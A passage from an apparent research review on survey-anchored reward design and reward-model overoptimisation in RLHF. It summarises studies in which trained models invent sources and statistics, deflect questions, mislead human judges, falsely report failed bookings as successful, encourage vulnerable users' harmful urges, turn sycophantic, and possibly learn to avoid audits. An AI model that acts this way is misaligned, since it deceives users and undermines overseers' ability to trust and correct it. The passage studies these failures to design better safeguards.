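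The evidence that this prevents hacking is indirect. The trained models did well even after adjustments for length and style, which suggests that they weren't just padding their answers. But the team did not measure how the gap between a training judge and a stronger one changed over time. The method also corrects the rubric's criteria but doesn't change how the judge reads the answer.

The developer of a survey-anchored reward can use such attacks to improve the extractor's instructions. For example, clarifying that a supporting source must address the specific advice stays within what respondents chose. But a new criterion, such as "mentions dangerous side effects", has no part-worth until people have answered questions about it. If the developer assigns one without surveying people, the reward is no longer fully anchored to the survey.

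### Checking facts outside the text

To detect an invented source reliably, the extractor has to look it up. A stronger judge or a better-worded criterion is not enough if the extractor is given only the answer. A program could search a library catalogue for the title, open the article and compare it with the advice.

Each check prevents a different exploit. The catalogue search removes credit for articles that don't exist, but the policy can still cite a real article on another subject. Comparing the article with the advice addresses that, but usually requires a language model to read both texts, which brings back the risk of misreading. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar limit in formal mathematics. The proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what the person who posed the problem intended.

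Automatic lookups also make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of mathematics checkers in which 38.5% of the rejected answers were correct, and differences in notation or formatting often caused the rejection. A catalogue search could similarly reject a real article because its title was abbreviated. Wrong rejections are safer than wrong acceptances, since the policy can learn to write titles in full.

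If checking every source costs too much, a developer could check a random tenth and penalise invented ones heavily. If an invented source earns 1.0 points when unchecked, its average reward becomes negative once the penalty exceeds 9 points. The policy would probably be slow to stop inventing sources, because it would receive the penalty only occasionally.

### Rewards for matching a survey answer

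A developer can avoid most of the extraction problem by limiting the policy to a few fixed answers. In *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how particular people or parties would answer political surveys. The model writes short reasoning and then chooses yes, no or, in two of the three datasets, neutral. The main reward is 1 point if the choice matches the real survey answer. The model can earn another point for using the required format and loses a little if its reasoning is longer or shorter than a set target.

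A program can read a choice between fixed options almost without error, so fine phrasing and fake citations don't raise the reward. The survey answer is itself the target, so there is also no need to estimate part-worths or assume that value is a weighted sum. But the reward then measures only whether the model reproduced a person's answer, which is much narrower than whether it wrote anything that person would find useful.

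The team trained a separate model for each of 18 Swiss candidates, six German parties and 21 American survey respondents, then tested it on questions it had not seen. For each answer option, they calculated an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's predictions that were right with the share of the actual answers it found, and then averaged the scores across options. The best models averaged 70.7% for the Swiss candidates, 53.2% for the German parties and 45.4% for the American respondents. Random guessing would give 50%, 33.3% and 33.3%, respectively.

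The models had the most trouble with neutral answers. A neutral answer can mean that a person is unsure, has no opinion or prefers not to say, so it may be an unclear target even when recorded perfectly. In the Swiss and American data, the models also represented people on the political left more accurately than those on the right.

The reward does not depend on the content of the reasoning. Berdoz and colleagues found that some of the reasoning was illogical or contained invented claims, and a model could still earn full reward if its final choice was right. A health assistant could be trained in the same format to choose between "call an ambulance", "see a doctor this week" and "treat at home", and rewarded when its choice matched that of a panel of nurses. The assistant could not raise its reward by inventing a source, but it would also have no incentive to explain its choice truthfully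 to the patient.

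## What overoptimisation experiments show

No published experiment appears to have trained a language model on part-worths from a human survey and then measured the gap to a gold reward. Some of the closest experiments score answers on a short list of attributes, but use the scores only to select among drafts, without training the policy. Others train the policy fully, but on a learned reward model or on a rubric whose weights come from experts or other language models. These experiments still provide evidence on whether a short list of weights slows the growth of the gap, and on what a policy does when developers replace one flawed reward with another.

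### The gold-reward method

Most researchers measure the gap as Gao and colleagues did, with a gold model in place of people. Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy.

Two short formulas fit the results. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set that policy's gold reward to zero. Gold reward is then

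- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

In both formulas, α governs the rise in gold reward and β governs the later decline. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted their results up to n = 60,000.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, gold reward under best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 drafts. Halving β doubles the peak to 2.5, but reaching it would take about 200 billion drafts. An experiment that stopped at 1,000 drafts would show no decline in either case.

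Gao and colleagues link the two coefficients to different kinds of error. Their proxy scores grew roughly in proportion to d, so the difference between that growth rate and α reflects the share of optimisation lost to noise. They attribute β mainly to the proxy's failures on text unlike its training data, and larger proxies had a smaller β. On this reading, a larger survey would mostly reduce the loss from noise, while a better extractor or a fuller list of attributes would mostly reduce the loss from unfamiliar text.

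A survey-anchored reward with a ceiling would not follow the same curves. The health reward cannot exceed 2.0, so it cannot keep growing in proportion to d. Once nearly every answer gets the top score, further changes to the policy can barely raise the reward. The gap can then stop growing even if the answers got that score by citing invented sources.

Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of data and the size of the policy. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance. More data raised the gold reward and narrowed the gap between proxy and gold rewards. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gap was about the same and its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence. They tested only these two policy sizes, and they warn that the trends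 may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward.

Aouad and colleagues also found that more data helped, with diminishing returns, even when random noise reversed a third of the labels. Their best-of-n experiments used 600 to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 drafts per prompt. They calculated what an ideal KL-penalised policy would score, but did not train one.

Overoptimisation does not require a separate reward model either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods such as DPO, which do not use one. Gao and colleagues' formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods when GPT-4 judged quality.

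Researchers could adapt the gold-reward method to surveys by using a gold model in place of respondents. They would write pairs of answers that vary the listed attributes, record which answer in each pair the gold model scores higher, fit part-worths to those choices and train a policy on the result. The gap between the policy's survey-based reward and its gold score would reflect sampling noise, misread attributes and omitted qualities, but not response bias, because the gold model's choices count as the truth. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their own experiments also leave out any difference between what labellers choose and what they really want.

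### Rewards made of several parts

A survey-anchored reward adds up several terms, and each can stop tracking quality at a different level. Moskovitz and colleagues found this in 2023 with rewards that combined several rule-based scores. Pushing every score as high as possible therefore takes some of them past the level where they track quality.

One remedy is to give each component of the reward a target instead of maximising it. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes the procedure and applies it to a single learned reward model. Developers first train policies without a KL penalty and plot quality against reward to find the reward at which quality stops improving. They then train a new policy to reach that reward while staying close to the starting model. This is a constrained optimisation, and the training procedure adjusts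 the weight on each constraint as it runs.

Suppose health answers improve until 70% of them cite a source, because the remaining questions, such as which number to call, don't need one. Suppose also that plain language helps until 95% of answers use it. Fixed part-worths of 1.0 and 0.6 would lead the policy to push both rates to 100%, while targets would stop it at 70% and 95%. But the developer needs another measure of quality to find those targets, and the adjusted weights no longer match the trade-offs that respondents made.

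*Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) is closer to a survey-anchored reward under full training. It builds a reward from readable features of the text, including length, repetition and relevance to the question, and varies the reward by question type. It then trains a policy on this reward by reinforcement learning and checks whether a gold reward model's score rises as the reward does. This design can test whether a few simple features keep the two scores moving together. But the researchers chose the features to imitate the gold model, so a close match would show that the gold model relies on such features, not that people value them.

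### Fourteen weights and best-of-256

The closest test of a short list of weights comes from *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*. A language model rated texts from 1 to 10 on 13 features, such as helpfulness, factual accuracy, readability and level of detail. With length added, the logistic regression had 14 weights. One version used GPT-3.5 to rate the features, and another used Flan-T5-XL, a model with 3 billion parameters. For comparison, the team also trained a standard reward model from Flan-T5-XL to score whole texts.

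The first experiment measured how much the reward depends on the particular comparisons used to fit it. The team split 20,000 comparisons into halves and fitted a standard model and a compositional model to each half. For each type, they used the first model to pick the best of up to 256 drafts and scored the winner with the second. As the number of drafts grew, the two standard models' scores moved further apart, while the two compositional models' scores stayed close. Compositional models were already consistent when fitted to about 500 comparisons.

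This advantage is expected from having few weights, but the test detects only sampling noise. Both compositional models used the same features and extractor, so comparing them could not reveal errors in the features or the extractor.

The second experiment followed the method of Gao and colleagues. A gold model labelled the data, and the team compared its scores with each proxy's as the number of drafts, n, grew. The gap between the scores grew for every kind of proxy, but it was smaller for the compositional models, and the gold score began to diverge later. The table gives the rank correlation between average proxy and gold scores as n increases, where 1 means they always rose together. As a separate measure of quality, it also shows how often the language model Claude 2 preferred the best of 16 drafts to a random one. The two datasets are HH-RLHF, which contains conversations with an AI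 assistant, and SHP, which contains replies to questions people posted online.

| Reward | Rank correlation, HH-RLHF | Rank correlation, SHP | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 weights, GPT-3.5 ratings | 0.997 | 0.981 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| 14 weights, Flan-T5 ratings | 0.926 | 0.928 | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Standard reward model | 0.665 | 0.057 | 58.8% | 56.4% |

The first row overstates the advantage of the GPT-3.5 version. Because of the cost, the team tested it only up to 16 drafts, where there is much less optimisation pressure than at 256. The second row is a fairer comparison, since both models started from Flan-T5-XL and were tested with the same number of drafts.

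Even there, the short list of weights may explain only part of the improvement. When the team used Flan-T5's helpfulness rating alone, the win rate on HH-RLHF was 70.7%, compared with 58.8% for the standard model and 74.2% for all 14 features. Most of the improvement in win rate therefore came from a general-purpose language model's rating of helpfulness. The team suggests that the standard model had too little data, and a standard model trained on much larger datasets reached 82.9%. The team did not repeat the gold-reward experiment with a single feature, so it is unclear how much the 14 weights contributed to the smaller gap.

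The fitted weights also depended on which model rated the text. Readability had a weight of 0.184 with GPT-3.5's ratings and −0.120 with Flan-T5's, although both versions learned from the same human choices. A policy trained on the second version would earn more reward for writing text that Flan-T5 rates as less readable. The features overlap, so the regression can shift weight among them. Surveys avoid this by varying the attributes independently, but a survey weight stays the same however poor the extractor is, whereas logistic regression tends to give less weight to a feature that the extractor measures badly.

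These experiments test selection among drafts rather than training, and they use weak models. The drafts came from a 780-million-parameter version of Flan-T5. When the prompt asked what one can create with the programming language Java, one draft was "Robots". When drafts are this poor, a reward can raise quality just by favouring a complete sentence, and selection is unlikely to find a bad answer polished enough to score well.

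*Dataset Featurization* follows up on this work with features that a language model discovers, again without training a policy. On SHP, the reward with 5 features was the most consistent across halves of the data. Using 50 features raised accuracy in predicting human choices from 61.9% to 67.9% but lowered the win rate of the drafts selected with the reward from 65.1% to 55%. A developer therefore cannot decide how many features to include from predictive accuracy alone.

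### Two reward models, two kinds of exploitation

Experiments that change the policy itself can show what training adds. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, use the economic term "rent" for proxy reward that is not matched by gold reward. They trained Qwen and Llama policies against Qwen and Llama reward models, in all four combinations, with three runs each. They trained both reward models on comparisons from the same pool, but gave fewer to the Qwen model, which was stronger, so that both predicted 79.8% of new comparisons correctly. The gold reward was the average of two larger reward models with 8 billion parameters each.

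Their main measure puts proxy and gold reward on the same scale and compares how much each rose during training:

capture index = 1 − (rise in gold reward / rise in proxy reward).

If the proxy rises by 2.0 and gold reward by 1.2, the index is 0.4, so 40% of the proxy's gain did not appear in gold reward. An index of 1 means that gold reward did not change, and an index above 1 means that it fell.

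After 600 training steps, the index ranged from 0.41 to 0.66. Gold reward stopped rising but fell at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty. A single run with a weaker penalty lost more gold reward than runs with stronger ones, and Gao and colleagues had found that a KL penalty acts like stopping training early.

Wang and colleagues then tested the policies on questions about 300 things that do not exist, such as the provisions of the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014", and separately on 300 ordinary factual questions.

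| Policy | Reward model | Capture index | Invents details | Leaves factual questions unanswered | Answers them correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (before training) | – | 83% | 10% | 41% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.41 | 97% | 10% | 35% |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.43 | 17% | 67% | 21% |
| Llama | None (before training) | – | 95% | 21% | 35% |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.61 | 100% | 10% | 30% |
| Llama | Llama | 0.66 | 30% | 98% | 2% |

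Neither reward model could check facts, and they rewarded different kinds of answers. The Qwen reward model scored confident details above admissions of uncertainty, and policies trained on it invented details almost every time. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to answers that seemed diligent, and policies trained on it learned to deflect by explaining how to look up an answer instead of giving one. The starting models already invented details in most cases, so invention increased much less than deflection did.

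This is the clearest evidence that exploitation can move instead of shrinking. For the same policy, replacing one reward model with the other hardly changed the capture index but reversed the behaviour. The two reward models would have scored equally on an accuracy test before training, which may partly explain why the gap was similar in size. Both rewards were also learned networks. A survey-anchored reward might have a smaller gap, and developers could at least partly see in advance what it favours. The health reward explicitly gives credit for sources and next steps, so a developer would know to look for invented sources and for answers that only tell patients to see a doctor.

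Training spreads faults that the proxy reward favours, but leaves in place those it fails to penalise. Neither reward model gave much weight to whether an answer was correct, so agreeing with a user's mistaken suggestion barely reduced proxy reward, though it lowered gold reward. Such agreement did not increase proxy reward either, and training did not make it more common.

To find which features earned the unbacked reward, the team removed one feature at a time from the answers and rescored them. For the Qwen policy trained on the Qwen reward model, formatting accounted for 35% of the increase in unbacked reward. Under the Llama reward model, formatting accounted for at most 4% and lists of outside resources for about 5%. Growth in length was associated with another 14% to 30%, depending on the combination, though this overlaps with formatting. Together, these visible features explain at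 most half of the unbacked reward. Much of the rest may come from the answers' claims, which are also what an extractor has the most trouble with.

### What selection experiments miss

Wang and colleagues also ran best-of-n sampling with the same models, and their results show how much divergence the tests of compositional preference models cover. Choosing the best of 256 drafts produces a KL divergence of at most 4.5, while the divergence by the end of reinforcement learning was between 112 and 261. KL is an imperfect way to compare the two methods, but the difference is very large.

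At a divergence of 4, the capture index was higher under training than under selection in one of the four combinations and lower in the other three, so training had not produced consistently more unbacked reward. Most of the exploitation came later. In one run with the Qwen policy and reward model, the index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600.

The policy also learned exploits that did not appear under best-of-n selection. Formatting earned no unbacked reward under best-of-n or early in training, but by step 600 it had become the largest visible source for the Qwen pair. Selection can only choose among drafts that the starting model already writes, while training can make a rare trick common and then build on it. The smaller gap for 14 weights at 256 drafts is therefore encouraging only for light optimisation, and we cannot infer from it how much a policy would exploit the extractor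 after hundreds of training steps.

### More data, shorter answers and a second opinion

More comparison data reduced exploitation. Wang and colleagues trained reward models from three families on 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 comparisons and used each to choose the best of 64 drafts. The average capture index fell from 0.42 to 0.25 to 0.17 as the data grew. They tested the effect of data only with this best-of-n selection, so the effect may be smaller or larger when a policy is trained against the reward model.

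A survey would probably gain less from the same increase. Additional comparisons can help a learned reward model capture qualities it previously missed, whereas more respondents would only make the health reward's four part-worths more precise.

Wang and colleagues tested two common repairs with the Qwen policy and reward model, and both made the answers worse. Two language models from another family compared the trained policy's answers with the starting model's. Without any repair, the trained policy's answers won 66.6% of the time. A length penalty cut the average answer from 424 tokens (word pieces) to 152, but the win rate fell to 60.4% and the capture index rose from 0.41 to 0.60. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* also reports that a length correction did not relieve overoptimisation and may have worsened it.

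This result is relevant because the health reward has a length term. Respondents would set the size of that term, whereas the researchers in the experiment tuned their penalty to keep answers near their original length. But both remove only one way to gain unearned reward. Even if padding no longer pays off, the policy can still gain reward by including a short invented source.

The other repair scored each answer with both the Qwen and the Llama reward model and used the lower score. The capture index fell to 0.22, and gold reward ended slightly higher than without the repair. Yet the win rate fell to 61.4%, and answers grew to 728 tokens. Anyone relying on gold reward alone would have counted this repair as a success. Gold reward is only a model of quality, so a test of a survey-anchored reward would need people, or at least independent judges, to check the final answers.

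### Frequent small fines

The most successful repair used some gold reward during training. Wang and colleagues audited a share of the policy's training answers and gave each audited answer its gold reward instead of the proxy reward, minus a penalty if the unbacked part exceeded a tolerance. They set the tolerance so that 90% of the starting model's answers would fall below it.

They kept the product of the audit probability and the fine constant, so the expected fine for a given excess was the same in each case. A standard economic model of crime predicts equal deterrence in all of them.

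| Training condition | Win rate over starting model | Capture index |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | 66.6% | 0.41 |
| Audit 2% at random, fine of 50 | 67.2% | 0.20 |
| Audit 5% at random, fine of 20 | 70.9% | 0.21 |
| Audit 20% at random, fine of 5 | 71.4% | 0.11 |
| Audit suspicious answers (about 8%) | 73.1% | 0.05 |
| Gold reward for every answer | 75.7% | −0.26 |

Frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones. Each tenfold increase in audit probability raised the win rate by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.5). Rare audits with large fines halved the capture index but barely improved judged answer quality. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to noise, because a few answers with very large fines dominate each training update. Audits at a 5% rate without fines brought the win rate only to 68.0%, so most of the benefit at that rate seems to come from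 the fines rather than the extra gold reward.

The same trade-off applies to random checks for invented sources in the health example. If 2% of answers are checked, the penalty must exceed 49 points for inventing a source to lower the expected reward. If 20% are checked, it must exceed only 4 points. These results favour checking 20%, although that requires ten times as many checks.

Auditing only suspicious answers gave the highest win rate of the partial audits, but it required more audits than random auditing at 5%. The system flagged an answer when the Qwen reward model scored it much higher than the Llama one did. Per thousand audits, random and targeted auditing raised the win rate about equally. As the policy changed, the two reward models disagreed more often, and the audit rate rose from the planned 5% to 8.2%. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold for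 an audit. This may be a first sign that the policy was learning to avoid audits, but the difference from random auditing was within the margin of error.

Auditing a survey-anchored reward means having people or a stronger model judge whole answers during training. They could notice the invented source or the bad advice about aspirin and lower the reward. This would reduce errors that a larger survey cannot correct, but it would also bring in judgements from outside the survey.

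The policies in these experiments had 1 to 2 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in three series of public models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and found that formatting increased during preference training in all three. This supports the formatting finding at a somewhat larger scale, but they did not measure how much of the larger models' reward was unbacked or test whether audits helped.

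### When developers fix the exploits they have found

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for clinical counselling and for creative writing. Each task had its own learned reward model and a separate benchmark to measure quality.

In both tasks, the reward kept rising while the benchmark score rose and then fell. The counselling score dropped from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 after 200 steps, and the writing score dropped from 58.9 to 54.8. The exploits were often crude. About 60% of the counselling replies came to begin with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

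Baldo and colleagues responded by adding readable penalties to the learned reward. Every five steps, a language model examined a sample of answers for unwanted patterns that the reward model seemed to favour, and could write a penalty for one of them. A second language model checked every new answer for the penalised patterns and subtracted 0.5 for each one it found. With these penalties, the final scores were 3.80 for counselling and 60.5 for writing. Both were higher than the best scores reached without penalties, so stopping the original training at its best point would not have matched them.

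Like the attributes in a survey-anchored reward, each penalty has a name, a weight and an extractor. But the list of penalties changes during training, and the researchers chose one weight for all of them. A survey could supply better weights for patterns that people can anticipate, but few designers would think to ask respondents about the word "galactic".

A survey-anchored reward would also never have rewarded that word directly, because only listed attributes count. The word could still spread if it happened to accompany a listed attribute, or if the extractor counted it as evidence of one. The survey would then offer no way to penalise it, and the developer would have to correct the extractor or add a term to the reward.

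Baldo and colleagues tested what happens after such a correction. They created about 15,000 new comparisons in which the better answer avoided the exploits found in counselling and the worse one contained at least one of them. They added these to the original 30,000 and retrained the reward model. Its test accuracy barely changed, at 78.6% compared with 78.5%. When they trained a new policy on it, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, and the policy developed mostly different exploits.

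Correcting the known faults of a learned reward model led the policy to exploit new ones. The health reward's four terms would leave fewer faults to exploit, but a policy that stops earning credit for invented articles could still misquote real ones.

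## Whether the policy can influence the survey

If respondents answered the survey before training began, the policy cannot change how much they said they valued sources, although it can learn to misquote a source. In the reward b̂·â, training then affects only â, the attributes that the extractor reports. The policy can exploit errors already in the weights b̂, but it can't add new ones.

Survey respondents never read the policy's answers, so the policy cannot persuade them that a bad answer is good. It also never talks to them, so it cannot learn which of them are easy to please. Changing people's tastes would not raise its reward either, because the weights estimated from the survey would stay the same. In ordinary RLHF, by contrast, people compare the model's own answers, and *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) points out that this lets the model influence the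 data behind its reward.

### Answers that convince without being right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes a model more accurate or only more convincing. One model with 7 billion parameters answered two-choice questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choices. Another model of the same size solved programming problems.

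The team then asked people to judge answers the models gave before and after training, using 250 questions per task. The 35 judges of the reading task had three minutes for each answer. The ten students who judged the programs had ten minutes for each one and could run the code. Judges earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
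|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: model of people's verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading: model of general chatbot comparisons | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming: passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely rose in any of the three cases. The trained reading model supported wrong answers with invented statistics or selective quotation, and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests the judges tried. The judges worked at least as hard as before, so carelessness does not explain the result. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness itself, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

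All three rewards were fixed before training, but that alone does not protect a reward from being exploited. The reading rewards came from people who had judged whole texts, so they reflected those people's tendency to favor confident arguments. The policy learned to exploit that tendency, and the same tricks worked on new judges.

A choice experiment avoids this because respondents judge listed attributes instead of whole texts. But the extractor still processes whole texts, and an invented statistic may fool it as easily as it fooled the judges. If developers train the extractor on labels from hurried readers, the reward will also reflect those readers' weaknesses.

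### Feedback from users

Users are easier to influence than hired raters because a policy can adapt to the person it is talking to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a safety-trained model with 8 billion parameters on positive and negative ratings from simulated users, mostly played by a language model of the same size.

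In one setting, a user asked for help booking a trip, but the booking tool always failed and the user could not see the error. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. After another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the lying stopped, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

In a second setting, users told a chatbot therapist about urges, such as the urge to take drugs. Williams and colleagues made some users "gameable", meaning that the chatbot could win their approval by behaving harmfully. Even when only 2% were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage their urges, while giving everyone else suitable advice. At that level, its scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity did not change, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

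Real users may differ from simulated ones, and the team designed the settings to encourage manipulation. Their explanation applies more widely, though. A model usually has no information about the hired annotator who will rate it, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. That protection disappears when annotators chat with the model before rating it. Respondents who finish a survey before training are better protected because they never interact with the model.

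A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI had first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

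Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the model, so OpenAI released it. The company completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

A survey-anchored reward would have contained no thumbs-up term, but it could still have produced flattery if the survey had listed an attribute such as "supportive tone" and respondents had valued it. Anchoring the reward also doesn't stop the policy from influencing the decision to release it, which in this case relied on ratings from people who had just used the model. Random audits of whole answers during training have a similar weakness if the auditors are people, because the policy's prose can influence them.

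### How a survey ages

A finished survey does not reflect later changes in what people want. Suppose the health survey estimated that every 100 words lower an answer's value by 0.2, but people later start reading most answers on a watch, and the true loss rises to 0.5. Adding a source that takes 300 words to cite and explain still raises the reward by 0.4, although it now lowers the answer's value by 0.5. The reward began to favour the wrong choice once the loss passed 0.33 per 100 words.

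The attributes in a survey can also go out of date. *Large Language Models for Market Research* (Wang, Zhang and Zhang, 2024) reanalysed a July 2020 survey of 1,971 US adults about hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines. One attribute was who endorsed the vaccine, and the options included "President Donald Trump" and "Vice President Joe Biden". By the end of January 2021, Biden was president and millions of Americans had received real vaccines. Researchers could not have learned how people weighed the choices they now faced by collecting more answers to the original questions.

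Training can also make a survey out of date even if nobody's preferences have changed. Respondents who valued "names a next step" probably pictured the kind of advice they were used to. A trained policy might end every answer by telling the user to see a doctor, which fits the description but doesn't much help someone with a minor cut. The survey would have to describe such answers for respondents to judge them.

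### What fresh feedback adds

The obvious remedy is to repeat the survey. The closest evidence comes from *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), which studied four rounds of feedback. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model chose the better answer in each pair. The team trained a new proxy reward model on these choices, then trained a 410-million-parameter policy against it.

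The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round, but most methods improved little after the third. Every method still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth round. In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence if training had restarted from the original model each round.

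Part of this improvement came from having more data. The best method trained the proxy on all the comparisons collected so far, and by the fourth round there were four times as many as in the first. But training on only the newest comparisons also prevented the collapse, with no increase in data, because fresh feedback covered the kind of text the policy had started to write.

Repeating the survey would not bring that benefit by itself. Respondents see attributes, not the policy's text, so asking the same questions again only updates the weights. To get the benefit, a developer would have to test and correct the extractor on the policy's newest answers, and add attributes for any qualities found in those answers that the survey didn't cover.

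The advice to keep all the old data applies here only if preferences are stable, as the gold model's were. Suppose two surveys of equal size each estimate a source's weight with a standard error of 0.1. Averaging them reduces the standard error to about 0.07, but if the true weight has changed between surveys, it also biases the estimate of the current weight by half the change. The average is therefore more accurate than the new survey alone only if the weight has changed by less than about 0.14.

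Wolf and colleagues also found that restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model was most reliable. Policies that continued from an overoptimised version often failed to recover, even with a better reward. This finding carries over more directly because it concerns the policy rather than the feedback. After a new survey, a developer should retrain from the original model instead of adjusting the current policy.

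### Respondents who have used the system

The policy could not change the gold model in these experiments, but people who answer a second survey may have used the assistant for a year, and their answers can reflect habits they picked up from it. If researchers also show them the assistant's answers as examples, the writing can sway them, as model-written answers swayed the judges in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

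A simple example with invented numbers shows how this can preserve an old mistake. Suppose that people who have never used the assistant give a source a weight of 0.5, and that habit raises this weight by 0.6 times the share of the assistant's answers that cite a source. The length added by each source lowers the reward by 0.6, and 10% of the starting model's answers cite one. After every survey of users, the developer retrains from the starting model with a KL penalty of strength 0.1.

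If the first survey correctly finds a weight of 0.5, later surveys settle at 0.53, and 5% of answers cite a source. If the first survey mistakenly finds 1.0, later surveys settle at 1.04, and 90% of answers cite a source. In the second case, the later surveys measure users' tastes accurately, but the first survey's error created those tastes, even though no single training run rewarded the policy for changing them.

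Wolf and colleagues connect repeated feedback to the theory of performative prediction, which covers predictions that change what they predict. A reward is performatively stable if retraining on the data it brings about produces the same reward. A known theorem guarantees that repeated retraining reaches a single stable point, but only if small changes in the reward cause small changes in the policy's output. Reinforcement learning often breaks that condition, and the example above has two stable points.

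Surveying people who have never used the assistant would break this loop, but they may differ from its users in age, health or education. A better design would recruit only people who have never used the assistant, give a randomly chosen half of them access for a month, and then survey both halves. Any difference in part-worths between the halves beyond sampling noise would then be an effect of exposure. Researchers would still have to judge whether users had learned something about good answers or merely grown used to the assistant's style.

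Attribute tables limit the other channel, because respondents who see "300 words, supporting source, technical language" read none of the policy's arguments. Researchers should write the tables themselves, since descriptions written by a language model, an option on Brauner's platform, could reintroduce persuasive wording. Running the survey outside the assistant also helps, because the policy then cannot identify future respondents from their conversations. These measures do not undo habits that respondents already have.

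### Surveys answered by language models

Because repeated surveys are expensive, some researchers have tried using language models to answer them instead of people. In *Using LLMs for Market Research*, Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2025) gave the same kind of choice experiment to GPT-3.5 Turbo and to groups of about 300 people. For laptop storage and memory, the willingness to pay estimated from the model's answers was 64% to 90% of the human estimate. But for fluoride in toothpaste, it was $8.20, compared with $2.60 for people. The model's answers also favored a smaller laptop screen, while people preferred a larger one.

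Training the model further on one human survey helped it predict the results of another on similar products. After training on ordinary toothpaste flavours, it correctly predicted that people would dislike cucumber and pancake. But training on laptops made most of its estimates for tablets worse, and the model never learned how preferences differ between groups of people. Women would pay $249 more for a MacBook than for a rival laptop and men would pay $50 less, but the retrained model estimated that women would pay $57 more and men $45 more. A reward based on these estimates would hide disagreements between groups that a survey can reveal.

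Wang and colleagues measured how simulated answers affect the part-worths. They took 50 to 200 human answers from the vaccine survey (five from each person) and added 1,000 answers from GPT models. They then compared the resulting part-worths with those estimated from the full human dataset. The table shows the change in average error, in percentage points, compared with using the human answers alone.

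| Source of simulated answers | Human answers | Simulated answers only | Simple pooling | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (newer version) | 50 | −8.9 | −9.9 | −13.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (newer version) | 200 | +4.1 | +1.6 | −0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | +15.7 | +13.1 | −15.6 |
| GPT-4o | 200 | +28.7 | +19.7 | −1.8 |
| GPT-4o, trained on 50 human answers | 50 | +4.8 | +3.2 | −16.7 |
| GPT-4o, trained on 50 human answers | 200 | +17.9 | +11.3 | −3.4 |

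The more capable GPT-4o was a worse stand-in for people than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Asking the models to reason step by step usually made them worse stand-ins too, perhaps because it made their choices more consistent than human ones.

The correction trains a small neural network on questions that both people and the model have answered, so that it learns to predict the human choice from the attributes and the model's choice. The network then predicts human choices for the 1,000 questions that only the model has answered, and the analyst fits the part-worths to the real and predicted choices together. With the retrained GPT-4o, this saved 79.8% of the human data at 50 answers and 24.9% at 200.

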